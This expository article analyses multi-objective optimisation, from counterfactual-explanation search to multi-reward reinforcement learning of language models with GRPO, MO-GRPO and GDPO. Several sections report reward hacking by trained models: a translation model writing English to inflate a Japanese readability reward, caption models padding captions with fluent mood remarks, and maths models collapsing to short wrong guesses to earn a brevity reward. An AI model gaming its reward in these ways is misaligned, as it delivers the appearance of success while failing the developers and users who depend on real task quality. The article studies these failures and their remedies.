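### The safeguards MOC already had

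MOC lets users fix features that a person cannot change, such as age, and restrict others to a realistic range. It can also penalize invalid candidates, which are those that miss the target by more than a chosen margin. If this option is on, MOC sorts the population into fronts and then moves the invalid candidates behind the last front, with the nearest misses first, so they are less likely to survive to the next round. Doyle-Finch and Freitas do not say whether they used this penalty.

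The penalty alone doesn't remove all invalid candidates from the results. Dandl and colleagues used it in their credit example, and MOC still returned 54 invalid candidates out of 136. *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023) describes a software package that includes MOC. In another credit example, with the margin set to zero, the package returned 42 invalid candidates out of 82. Invalid candidates probably remain because the package returns the non-dominated candidates from all rounds, including those that the penalty had pushed out of the population.

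The package therefore has a function that deletes invalid candidates after the search. Using it takes one line of code and requires no priority order among the other three objectives. If MOC's users applied it, most of the lexicographic method's advantage in the table would disappear. Its remaining advantage would be that it directs the search towards valid candidates and chooses one of them.

Other methods require validity. WhatIf, also in the package, considers only real cases that already have the desired prediction and returns the nearest. GeCo, another evolutionary method that Doyle-Finch and Freitas review, adds at least 1 to the score of every invalid candidate, so all valid candidates rank ahead of invalid ones as long as distances stay between 0 and 1. But GeCo combines its other objectives in a weighted sum. In one experiment, raising the weight on sparsity produced counterfactuals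 that each changed a single feature by a large amount.

### What a priority order costs

A lexicographic search needs an order of objectives that the user can justify. There is an obvious case for putting validity first here, as there may be for correctness in language-model training. It is less clear whether distance or sparsity should come next, so Doyle-Finch and Freitas tested both orders. In *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, Freitas (2024) accepts that Pareto dominance is the natural choice for users with no preference among the objectives, and proposes combining it with the lexicographic approach.

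Critics also object that the threshold is as arbitrary as a weight. Freitas concedes that it partly acts like a weight, since a smaller threshold produces fewer ties and gives an objective more influence. He argues that it causes less trouble in practice because whole-number objectives need no threshold and tiny differences in the others rarely matter. This seems right for most comparisons, but a threshold can still let a degenerate solution through.

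For example, in the lexicographic results for neural networks on the income data without resilience, the version that put sparsity second returned 55 candidates with an average of 0.982 changed features. That makes 54 changes in total, so at least one candidate changed nothing. The threshold probably explains this. If a person's original probability is 0.495, the unchanged data scores 0.005 on validity and ties with every valid candidate that scores 0. It then ranks first on sparsity because it changes no features. The four invalid candidates in this group missed the target by less than 0.007 on average, which fits this explanation.

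Adding resilience largely fixes this problem. A fully resilient candidate scores −1, so a near miss at 0.005 no longer ties with it. With resilience added, all candidates in the same setting were valid, and the valid share across the 15 combinations rose from about 89% to 98%. A simpler fix would be to set the validity threshold to zero.

Some failures had causes other than ties. For support vector machines on one of the credit datasets, only about 43% of the lexicographic candidates were valid without resilience, and the average miss was well above the threshold. In at least some of those runs, the final population contained no valid candidate.

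Thresholds can also make pairwise comparisons inconsistent. Freitas gives an example with two classifiers, where accuracy comes before fairness and the threshold is 0.01. One has an accuracy of 0.70 and a fairness of 0.80, and the other has 0.69 and 0.85. They tie on accuracy, so the second wins on fairness. A third classifier with 0.68 and 0.90 beats the second in the same way, but loses to the first, whose lead of 0.02 on accuracy exceeds the threshold. Each classifier beats one of the others and loses to one, so the winner can depend on which pairs the search compares.

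The larger problem is that any gain on a higher priority outweighs any loss on the lower ones. If accuracy ranks first, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.72 and a fairness of 0.05 beats one with an accuracy of 0.70 and a fairness of 0.80, although it gives up 0.75 of fairness for 0.02 of accuracy. Lexicographic comparison rejects candidates that fail on the first objective but can accept ones that fail on all the others. Putting validity first is reasonable, because an explanation that doesn't change the decision is worthless, but a strict ordering of accuracy and fairness is much harder to justify.

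### Dropping candidates with no novelty

A filter can also remove degenerate solutions without ranking the objectives. Obayashi, Kawagoe and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, used one to look for research ideas. They placed 99 papers on aerodynamic optimisation on a two-dimensional map, with similar papers generally close together, and scored 441 grid locations on four objectives, where higher is better. A promising location should lie on a boundary between research areas, be novel, sit where content changes quickly across the map, and have enough nearby papers to support a hypothesis.

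The novelty score depends on the distance to the nearest paper. It is zero for the closest 20% of locations, which would repeat existing work, and for the most remote 2%, where the map is based on little evidence. It is highest between the 60th and 85th percentiles of distance.

This shape prevents one kind of degenerate solution. If novelty always rose with distance, the location farthest from any paper would score highest on novelty and so would always be on the Pareto front. To see what such a search would find, Obayashi and colleagues selected the 16 locations farthest from any paper. All lay on the edge of the map, and their average support was 0.086, compared with 0.828 for the locations the full method chose.

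An early version of the method had six objectives and left 139 locations non-dominated. The researchers then used two reliability measures as checks instead of objectives, which cut the front to 19 locations. Three of these had a novelty score of zero. Dominance sets no minimum score, so a location beside an existing paper can stay on the front if no other location matches all its scores on the other objectives. The researchers dropped these three and called the remaining 16 the "practical Pareto front".

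Using the filter assumes that no amount of support or boundary strength can make up for zero novelty. That is easy to defend when the aim is to find something new. Although the filter needs no explicit weight for novelty, choosing where the novelty score becomes zero is itself a judgement about how much novelty is worth. A location just below the 20th percentile of distance is removed, while one just above it stays, even with a novelty score close to zero. Obayashi and colleagues acknowledge that the band is heuristic. They also measure novelty only against their 99 papers, so a location that passes the filter may describe work already published elsewhere.

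## A translation model trained for accuracy and readability

Developers of language models rarely use Pareto dominance to guide training. They usually add several rewards together and train the model to increase the total. This can also produce a degenerate solution. When researchers trained models to translate English into Japanese that was both accurate and easy to read, one model raised its readability score by writing in English instead of Japanese.

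### How GRPO combines several rewards

The researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses from the current model.
2. Score each response on every reward and add up its scores.
3. Subtract the group's mean total from the response's total.
4. Divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's totals. This gives the response's *advantage*.
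5. Adjust the model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

The advantage is A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is the response's total reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the total rewards in its group. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Suppose that a model produces four translations of one sentence, with these invented scores:

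| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate Japanese | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1.32 | −0.55 |
| Accurate, simpler Japanese | 0.70 | 0.66 | 1.36 | −0.18 |
| Less accurate Japanese | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.30 | −0.73 |
| English text | 0.56 | 0.98 | 1.54 | 1.46 |

The English text is the least accurate response, but it is the only one with a positive advantage. GRPO would make similar responses more likely and all three Japanese translations less likely. The two rewards have equal weight in the total, but readability varies by 0.38 within the group and accuracy by only 0.16, so readability has more effect on the advantages.

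### Why the reward with more variation dominates

The researchers who developed MO-GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, proved that this happens in general. They measured a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Write σᵢ for the standard deviation of reward i, and Xᵢ for the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. The proof has three steps:

1. The advantage is the total reward, shifted and divided by σ. The covariance of reward i with the advantage is therefore its covariance with the total, divided by σ.
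2. The total includes reward i itself, so the covariance of reward i with the total is σᵢ² + Xᵢ.
3. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. These are σᵢ for the reward and 1 for the advantage.

The correlation is therefore (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σσᵢ). If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ, so each reward's influence is proportional to its standard deviation. The proof assumes a very large group, because the mean and standard deviation of a small sample are unreliable.

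In the researchers' toy case, two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. If they are uncorrelated, their total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second, so the model can learn almost nothing about the first reward from it.

This makes the result depend on units. Reporting accuracy as a percentage instead of a fraction would multiply its standard deviation by 100 and could reverse which response GRPO favours. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the variance of one accounts for about 91% of the variance of the total. That reward also largely determines the number GRPO divides by in step 4.

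A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out step 4, but this doesn't correct the imbalance. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same number changes only how much that group's prompt counts relative to other prompts, not the order of the advantages or their correlation with each reward.

*Two is better than one* (2026) compares two training runs of a small Qwen model that differed only in whether they normalised each reward before adding them or added them first. Accuracy stayed near its peak in the run that normalised first, but peaked early and then drifted down in the other. The paper attributes the difference to the reward with the higher variance.

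### The model that stopped writing Japanese

For the translation experiment, the MO-GRPO researchers trained three models with about three billion parameters each: Sarashina, which specialises in Japanese, and the general-purpose models Qwen and Llama. One reward, BLEURT, is a learned measure of how closely a translation matches the meaning of a reference translation, and it stands in for accuracy. The other, jReadability, estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. The researchers also had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the translations. Its judgments were not used in training, so they provide a partial check on both proxies.

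Trained with GRPO, the Llama model learned to output English text instead of a Japanese translation. The table shows this model's results. The untrained base model has a win rate of 50% by definition.

| Training method | BLEURT | jReadability | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

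MO-GRPO's model dominates the base model because it is slightly better on both training rewards. None of the three trained models dominates another, because the models with more readable output are less accurate. The Pareto front therefore consists of the three trained models, but the judge preferred the base model to two of them.

GRPO trained the model on a summed reward, so Pareto dominance did not cause this failure. The front only describes the finished models. Ranking those models by total reward would not have exposed the problem, because GRPO's model has the highest total despite having the worst win rate. Its total is 1.50, compared with 1.40 for Dr. GRPO, 1.35 for MO-GRPO and 1.32 for the base model.

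A limit on exchange rates would be hard to set here because BLEURT scores, which measure accuracy, vary much less than readability scores. Across four kinds of text, the base Llama model's readability scores had a standard deviation 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its BLEURT scores. Moving from MO-GRPO's model to GRPO's gains 0.21 of readability and loses 0.06 of accuracy. That is a rate of only 0.29 of accuracy lost per unit of readability gained, which understates the loss because of the difference in spread.

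English gets a high readability score because of how jReadability calculates it. The formula, given on the PyPI page for *jReadability*, a Python version of the measure, starts at 11.724 and subtracts points for long sentences and for the percentages of verbs, particles, native Japanese words and Japanese words of Chinese origin. If the software counts no English words in any of these categories, a 20-word English sentence loses points only for its length and scores about 10.6, which is above 6.5, where the easiest level for Japanese text ends. The measure's designers made it for people learning Japanese, so they had no reason to check that the text was Japanese.

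The other two models, Qwen and Sarashina, also showed reward hacking under GRPO, to different degrees. In a separate test of Sarashina, the problem worsened with the number of translations sampled per sentence. With two samples, GRPO improved both scores, from 0.66 to 0.67 on BLEURT and from 0.70 to 0.77 on readability. With six, readability rose to 0.87, but BLEURT fell from 0.66 to 0.64. A plausible reason is that larger groups are more likely to include an unusually "readable" response, which then receives a large advantage.

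### Repairing the reward instead of the method

A second experiment, on translation from English to Chinese, helps separate the readability measure's flaw from GRPO's. It used TRank, a multilingual readability measure whose scores varied at least ten times as much as BLEURT's. The researchers counted how often each Llama model wrote something other than Chinese. They then repeated the training with a large penalty on the readability reward for any output that language-detection software did not identify as Chinese.

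| Training method | Not Chinese, original reward | Not Chinese, with penalty | Judge's win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Either repair would have prevented most of the damage. MO-GRPO reduced the share of non-Chinese output even with the faulty reward, and ordinary GRPO worked well once the reward penalised the wrong language, with a win rate only 2.5 percentage points below MO-GRPO's. The faulty measure rewarded output in the wrong language, and the imbalance between rewards left the accuracy reward too weak to prevent it.

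A penalty is the better fix when developers know what to penalise. Here they could find the problem by reading a few outputs, and software could detect it reliably. The advantage of changing the normalisation is that developers do not need to know in advance how the model will exploit a reward.

### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO changes the order of the steps. For each reward, it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, and only then adds the results. For the four invented translations, this gives:

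| Translation | Normalised accuracy | Normalised readability | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate Japanese | 0.84 | −0.69 | 0.16 |
| Accurate, simpler Japanese | 0.56 | −0.34 | 0.22 |
| Less accurate Japanese | 0.00 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| English text | −1.40 | 1.48 | 0.08 |

The accurate, simpler translation now has the largest advantage, and the English text drops to third place. In the toy case with standard deviations of 1 and 5, each reward would have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Changing a reward's units no longer affects the advantages, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves its normalised scores the same.

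With two rewards, MO-GRPO always gives both the same correlation with the advantage, even when the rewards are correlated with each other. With three or more, the correlations can differ. If two of three rewards measure the same thing and the third is independent, the formula gives correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45. A developer who adds a second readability reward would therefore weaken the accuracy reward's correlation with the advantage again.

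The Sarashina model reached 0.69 on BLEURT, close to the 0.70 it reached when the researchers trained it on BLEURT alone. Its scores hardly changed with group size. The researchers also tried dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, estimated in advance from older translation data, and again found no reward hacking. They conclude that a reasonable scale for the rewards matters more than recalculating it for every group. But the mean and spread of the scores differ between kinds of text, such as news and social media, so fixed values may not suit new data.

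The benefit was smaller on larger models. GRPO caused no clear harm to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It lowered the BLEURT score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.59 to 0.57, while MO-GRPO raised it to 0.62. The Llama model's readability score was already 0.89 before training and stayed there with MO-GRPO. That is close to the score of the smaller model that had learned to write English, so the Llama model may have been writing some English from the start. The researchers do not discuss this.

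Separate normalisation also doesn't stop a model from raising its total reward by writing English. The small Llama model trained with GRPO gained about one standard deviation in readability and lost about 0.6 in accuracy, measured against the spread of the base model's scores across test passages. Its normalised total would still be higher than that of the model trained with MO-GRPO. This comparison is rough, because the spread between translations of one sentence may differ from the spread across passages. But it suggests that MO-GRPO worked by weakening the early pull towards English, and that a stronger pull or longer training could still make it fail. In later tests on maths and coding, Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO collapsed too.

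Balancing the rewards can also leave a model almost unchanged. In a test of general instruction-following, the researchers combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the Llama model's score from the reward model from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.28 and 0.42. The researchers consider it best to stay close to the base model when two important rewards conflict. That is reasonable if the base model already has the right balance, but a developer who wanted better answers would have gained almost nothing.

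Dividing a reward by its standard deviation can also make training updates noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this happens in GRPO when a reward varies little among responses to a prompt. The same arithmetic applies to each reward in MO-GRPO. If two translations score 0.700 and 0.701 on accuracy, their normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71, the same as if they had scored 0.3 and 0.9. The difference of 0.001 is probably meaningless, but it affects training as much as a difference of 0.6 would.

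The MO-GRPO paper notes that giving objectives equal influence may be wrong when one matters more, such as safety compared with style, or when one reward is less reliable. It suggests multiplying the normalised rewards by weights, which would bring back the problem of choosing the weights.

### GDPO and the information lost in a total

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the same method to solve a different problem with summing rewards. Suppose a response can earn one point for correctness and one for format, and GRPO samples two responses. If their totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If their totals are 0 and 2, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages, although the second response now satisfies both objectives instead of one. Normalising each reward separately gives advantages of −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

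Summing rewards also hides which objective a response satisfied. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem for fixed weights, where a correct but badly formatted answer can have the same total as a wrong but well-formatted one. Suppose two of four responses satisfy only the format reward, one satisfies only the correctness reward and one satisfies neither. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of 0.50. Normalising each reward separately gives 0.37 to the two well-formatted responses and 0.63 to the correct one. The correct response gets a larger advantage because fewer responses in the group are correct than well formatted, not because correctness matters more.

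Normalising the rewards separately doesn't recover every difference. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights, the two sets of normalised scores cancel, so every advantage is zero, as with GRPO, although Liu and colleagues state that their method would produce non-zero advantages.

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward separately, adds the results, and then normalises the sums across all prompts in the training batch. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

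Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In the first, models learned to call external software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for using the required format. In the second, models solved maths problems, with rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The table shows some of the results, including those on AIME, a difficult American school maths competition.

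| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, tool calls: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, tool calls: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME: over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME: accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME: over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

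GDPO did better than GRPO on every measure in this table. Across three models and five maths benchmarks, it produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 combinations and was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. On AIME, though, training with either method made every model less accurate, so both methods shortened answers at some loss of accuracy. The third task, coding, added a reward for code that runs without errors. With three rewards, GDPO mostly matched GRPO's share of passed tests and had fewer bugs and overlong answers.

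The tool-calling experiment also tested GRPO without division by the standard deviation. This version learned to make correct calls almost as often as ordinary GRPO, but never used the correct format in the final evaluation. Variance dominance may have contributed, since correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores only from 0 to 1. But it cannot fully explain the failure, because ordinary GRPO gives the two rewards the same relative influence within each group and reached 76% on format.

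Even with normalisation, the models learned the easier reward first. In the maths runs on the smallest model, both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than the other method. Lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit on AIME.

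Giving the length reward only to correct answers helped more. Training the larger DeepSeek model with GDPO then raised its accuracy on AIME from 55.4% to 57.7%, although 12.3% of its answers exceeded the limit. With the same reward, GRPO reached only 53.3% and exceeded the limit more than twice as often. Like the lexicographic method for counterfactual explanations, this condition puts one objective first, but here a wrong answer earns no reward for being short.

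### Image captions

In the translation and tool-calling experiments, the rewards had different spreads or ranges. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found in *BalCapRLa* that summing can also fail when every reward runs from 0 to 1. They trained models to describe images, with continuous rewards for the share of correct claims, coverage of a reference caption, and writing quality. They tested the models on three separate benchmarks. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a caption helps answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions in pairs and can give negative scores.

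| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Rewards summed, then normalised | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Rewards normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| Separately, without the writing reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 |

Here, training on the summed reward produced a model that the untrained model dominates on the benchmarks. A Pareto dominance test would have excluded it, but did not exclude the failed model in the translation experiment. Variance dominance may still have contributed, since equal ranges do not guarantee equal variances, but Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to information lost when the rewards are summed.

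Better normalisation cannot prevent an objective from getting worse if the developers leave it out of the reward. The model trained without the writing reward has the best scores on the first two benchmarks, so it stays on the Pareto front, but its captions are nearly three times as long as the untrained model's and lose more often in direct comparisons.

Separate normalisation cannot correct a faulty proxy either. Ye and colleagues counted a claim as correct only if it referred to something a person could point to in the image. When they removed this condition, the model filled its captions with fluent remarks about mood and composition, such as praise for a photograph's sense of calm. Even with separate normalisation, the model scored 39.2, 63.5 and −85.7, worse than the untrained model on all three benchmarks.

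## Maths and coding models rewarded for correctness and brevity or speed

Training on several rewards can fail even when each reward measures what it should, if one is much easier to earn than the others. Li and colleagues trained models with one point for a correct answer to a maths problem and one for answering in fewer than 200 tokens. One problem was to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone reasoned for 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards gave only a final answer, which was 8 tokens long and wrong.

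Li and colleagues call this failure *multi-reward hacking*. It occurs when the policy that maximises the combined reward does worse on the true reward than a policy with a lower combined reward. Under this definition, it can occur even when every individual reward is sound.

### Two ways to answer a prompt

To explain the failure, Li and colleagues reduce training to a choice between actions on a single prompt. The *easy* action is always brief and occasionally correct, like a bare guess. The *hard* action is usually correct and occasionally brief, like a worked solution. A third action earns nothing. Two numbers describe the prompt:

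- *Compatibility*, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards at once. It is the same for the easy and hard actions.
- The *primary success rate*, ρ, is the chance that the hard action still gives a correct answer when it does not earn both rewards.

The easy action is therefore correct with probability η and brief with probability 1. The hard action is brief with probability η and correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard action is correct with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

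| Action | Correct | Brief | Sum | Weighted 0.9 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Hard | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

Both actions are Pareto-optimal, because each is better than the other on one objective. The easy action has the higher sum. A response that is only brief earns one point, as does one that is only correct. The easy action always earns its point, but the hard action earns nothing with probability (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09, which equals the gap between the two sums.

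If the developer's true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the hard action is far better, and training on the plain sum is multi-reward hacking. More generally, hacking occurs when ρ times the true weight on correctness exceeds the true weight on brevity. On a prompt so difficult that ρ is only 0.1, that product is 0.09, just below 0.1, so a quick guess is the right choice even for this developer.

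Moving from the hard action to the easy one loses 0.81 of correctness and gains 0.90 of brevity, which is 0.9 units of correctness lost per unit of brevity gained. A developer who refused to lose more than one unit of correctness per unit of brevity would therefore still accept the guess.

### Why a weighted sum picks an end point

A model can also mix the two actions at random. If it chooses the hard action with probability p, its average scores are 0.10 + 0.81p on correctness and 1 − 0.90p on brevity. As p goes from 0 to 1, these scores trace a straight front between the two actions. Their sum is 1.10 − 0.09p, which is highest when the model never chooses the hard action (p = 0).

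Changing the weights only moves the optimum from one end to the other. If correctness has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the total changes by 1.71w − 0.90 for each unit of p. The total falls as p increases if w is below about 0.526, and rises if w is above it. At the threshold itself, every mixture has the same total, so no weight makes an even mixture the unique optimum.

*Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026) gives the same example in its simplest form, a front on which the two scores always add up to 1. It also proves that, for any set of solutions, almost every choice of positive weights selects at most one combination of scores. That combination is always at one end of a straight front, but on a front that bulges outward, towards better scores, it can lie in the middle and move gradually as the weights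 change.

A front that bends inward is worse, because every point in the middle lies below the straight line between the ends. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) tried 99 weights on such a front, minimising two scores, and obtained only the end points. The balanced point loses for the same reason that (0.45, 0.45) lost to (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first section. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) therefore advises caution with weighted sums when the shape of the front is unknown.

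Other scoring rules can select points in the middle of the front. Squaring each score's distance from its best possible value before applying the weights, for example, makes weights of 0.6 and 0.4 select the point (0.4, 0.6) on Klemenc and Scagliotti's straight front. This does not help in Li and colleagues' setting, because GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the translation experiment, scores each response separately, and squaring a reward that is either 0 or 1 has no effect.

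### What the theorem assumes

A higher expected sum does not by itself guarantee that training will end at the easy action, particularly if the model starts out favouring the hard one. Li and colleagues prove that it does under these assumptions:

1. There are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and the three actions described above.
2. Compatibility and the primary success rate are both below 1.
3. The combining rule is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping the two rewards leaves the result unchanged. It pays more for one reward than for none, and no less for two than for one.
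4. Each training step follows the average GRPO update instead of one based on a random sample. Groups contain at least two responses, and every action starts with some probability.

The probability of the easy action then approaches 1 from any starting point.

The main step of the proof compares the two actions on the same random draws. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, the easy action always earns one reward, while the hard action earns one with probability ρ and none with probability 1 − ρ. The easy action's reward is therefore never lower and sometimes higher. GRPO's advantage rises with a response's own reward, so the easy action also has the higher average advantage.

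The hard action can still become more likely at first, because the model seldom samples the easy action if it starts with a low probability. Li and colleagues computed one case with the numbers in the table, groups of eight, and a model that starts at 5% on the easy action and 45% on the hard one. The probability of the hard action rises at first, but the easy one then overtakes it and reaches 99% after 10,235 steps. The takeover can be extremely slow when either compatibility or the success rate is high, and in one case with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 it took a million steps.

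The theorem also covers Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, but not MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately. In the same case, MO-GRPO also ends at the easy action, but it stays at the hard one if compatibility rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

### Nine-token answers to maths problems

Li and colleagues then trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on the hard problems in the Big-Math dataset. Each run lasted 500 steps, with answers capped at 512 tokens. They tested the trained models on 1,498 other problems using *pass@4*, the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

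| Training reward or method | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: tokens | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Constraint on brevity | 0.140 | 9 | 0.222 | 9 |
| PG-OT, based on Pareto fronts | 0.151 | 9 | 0.203 | 9 |
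| Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 29 | 0.212 | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 9 | 0.217 | 9 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

A nine-token answer has room for little more than a number. The smaller model trained on the sum is right 11.9% of the time with one sample and only 13.8% with four, so it probably repeats nearly the same guess each time.

Six of the nine trained versions of the 1.7B model are non-dominated on pass@4 and answer length, but four of those six have largely stopped solving problems. The correctness-only model has the highest pass@4, and Trust-Anchored Gating scores slightly lower with much shorter answers. Pass@4 is far lower for the other four, which are the 0.9-to-0.1 model at 40 tokens, Dr. GRPO at 29, and MO-GRPO and PG-OT, which tie at 9. The model trained on the sum is dominated only because MO-GRPO and PG-OT are 0.013 more accurate at the same length, a difference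 smaller than the measurement noise of about 0.02.

In this plot, the exchange rate does separate the useful models from the rest. Going from correctness-only training to Trust-Anchored Gating lowers pass@4 by 0.026 for every 100 tokens saved. Going from there to the 0.9-to-0.1 model lowers it by 0.139 per 100 tokens, more than five times as much.

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with a deliberately faulty reward that gave one point for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer. After training on the sum of the rewards, at least 99.9% of each model's answers were negative, and pass@4 fell to 0.026 for the smaller model and 0.041 for the larger one. MO-GRPO and Dr. GRPO did no better.

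### Smaller weights

Giving the less important reward a smaller weight did not reliably prevent collapse. For brevity, a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for correctness failed on both models. For negative answers, it worked on the 4B model, which reached 0.616 with only 4.1% negative answers, but failed on the 1.7B model. Li and colleagues tried five weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model, and a smaller weight only delayed the collapse. Rubric Dropout, which ignores the extra reward in a random half of the groups, had the same mixed results on negative answers and failed on brevity.

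The run that weighted correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 failed because it ended well below the best available value of its own reward. Its final 1.7B model scores 0.155 on correctness and 0.996 on brevity, a weighted total of 0.239. The correctness-only model scores 0.310 and 0.114, which gives 0.290 under the same weights. The plain-sum run failed for a different reason, since its model did maximise its reward, with a total of 1.119 against 0.424 for the correctness-only model.

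Li and colleagues trace the failure of small weights to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong, three of them brief and five long. With a brevity weight of 0.1, each brief response gets a reward of 0.1 and each long one gets 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the brief responses have an advantage of 1.29 and the long ones −0.77. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages. The weight therefore hardly affects the advantages on difficult prompts, where most groups contain no correct answer.

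They calculated the largest safe brevity weight in the two-action model when no response can earn both rewards. The table gives it as a fraction of the correctness weight. A value of 1 means any brevity weight below the correctness weight is safe, and 0 means even a thousandth of the correctness weight is too much.

| Primary success rate | Starting at 85% hard action | Starting at 60% easy action |
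|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A training set mixes easy and difficult prompts, so a weight that is safe for some is unsafe for others. Dr. GRPO avoids part of this problem by omitting the division. The safe fraction in the model then equals the primary success rate, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would be safe wherever that rate exceeds about 0.11. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so this simple alternative remains untested in their work.

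Another option is to change the weights during training. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* reports the same collapse in a maths task with rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Its remedy raises a reward's weight when that reward lags behind the others on average, fluctuates, or stops improving. The table shows averages for Qwen3-4B on three maths benchmarks.

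| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The model trained with adaptive weights dominates the untrained model, but the model trained with equal weights does not, because it became worse at maths. Neither trained model dominates the other, and ranking them by the plain average would favour the equal-weight model. Adaptive weighting worked here because accuracy was the reward that lagged. With equal starting priorities, it would favour an unimportant reward just as much if that reward were hard to earn.

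### Constraints and the minimum rule

Li and colleagues also tried a constraint that at least half of the answers should be brief. The weight on brevity started at 0.5 and fell whenever the model exceeded this target. Once the model exceeded it, the weight reached zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The 1.7B model still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.140, probably because it no longer produced any worked solutions for the correctness reward to reinforce. The constraint protected brevity, which was never at risk, so requiring a minimum level of correctness would be a fairer test of constraints.

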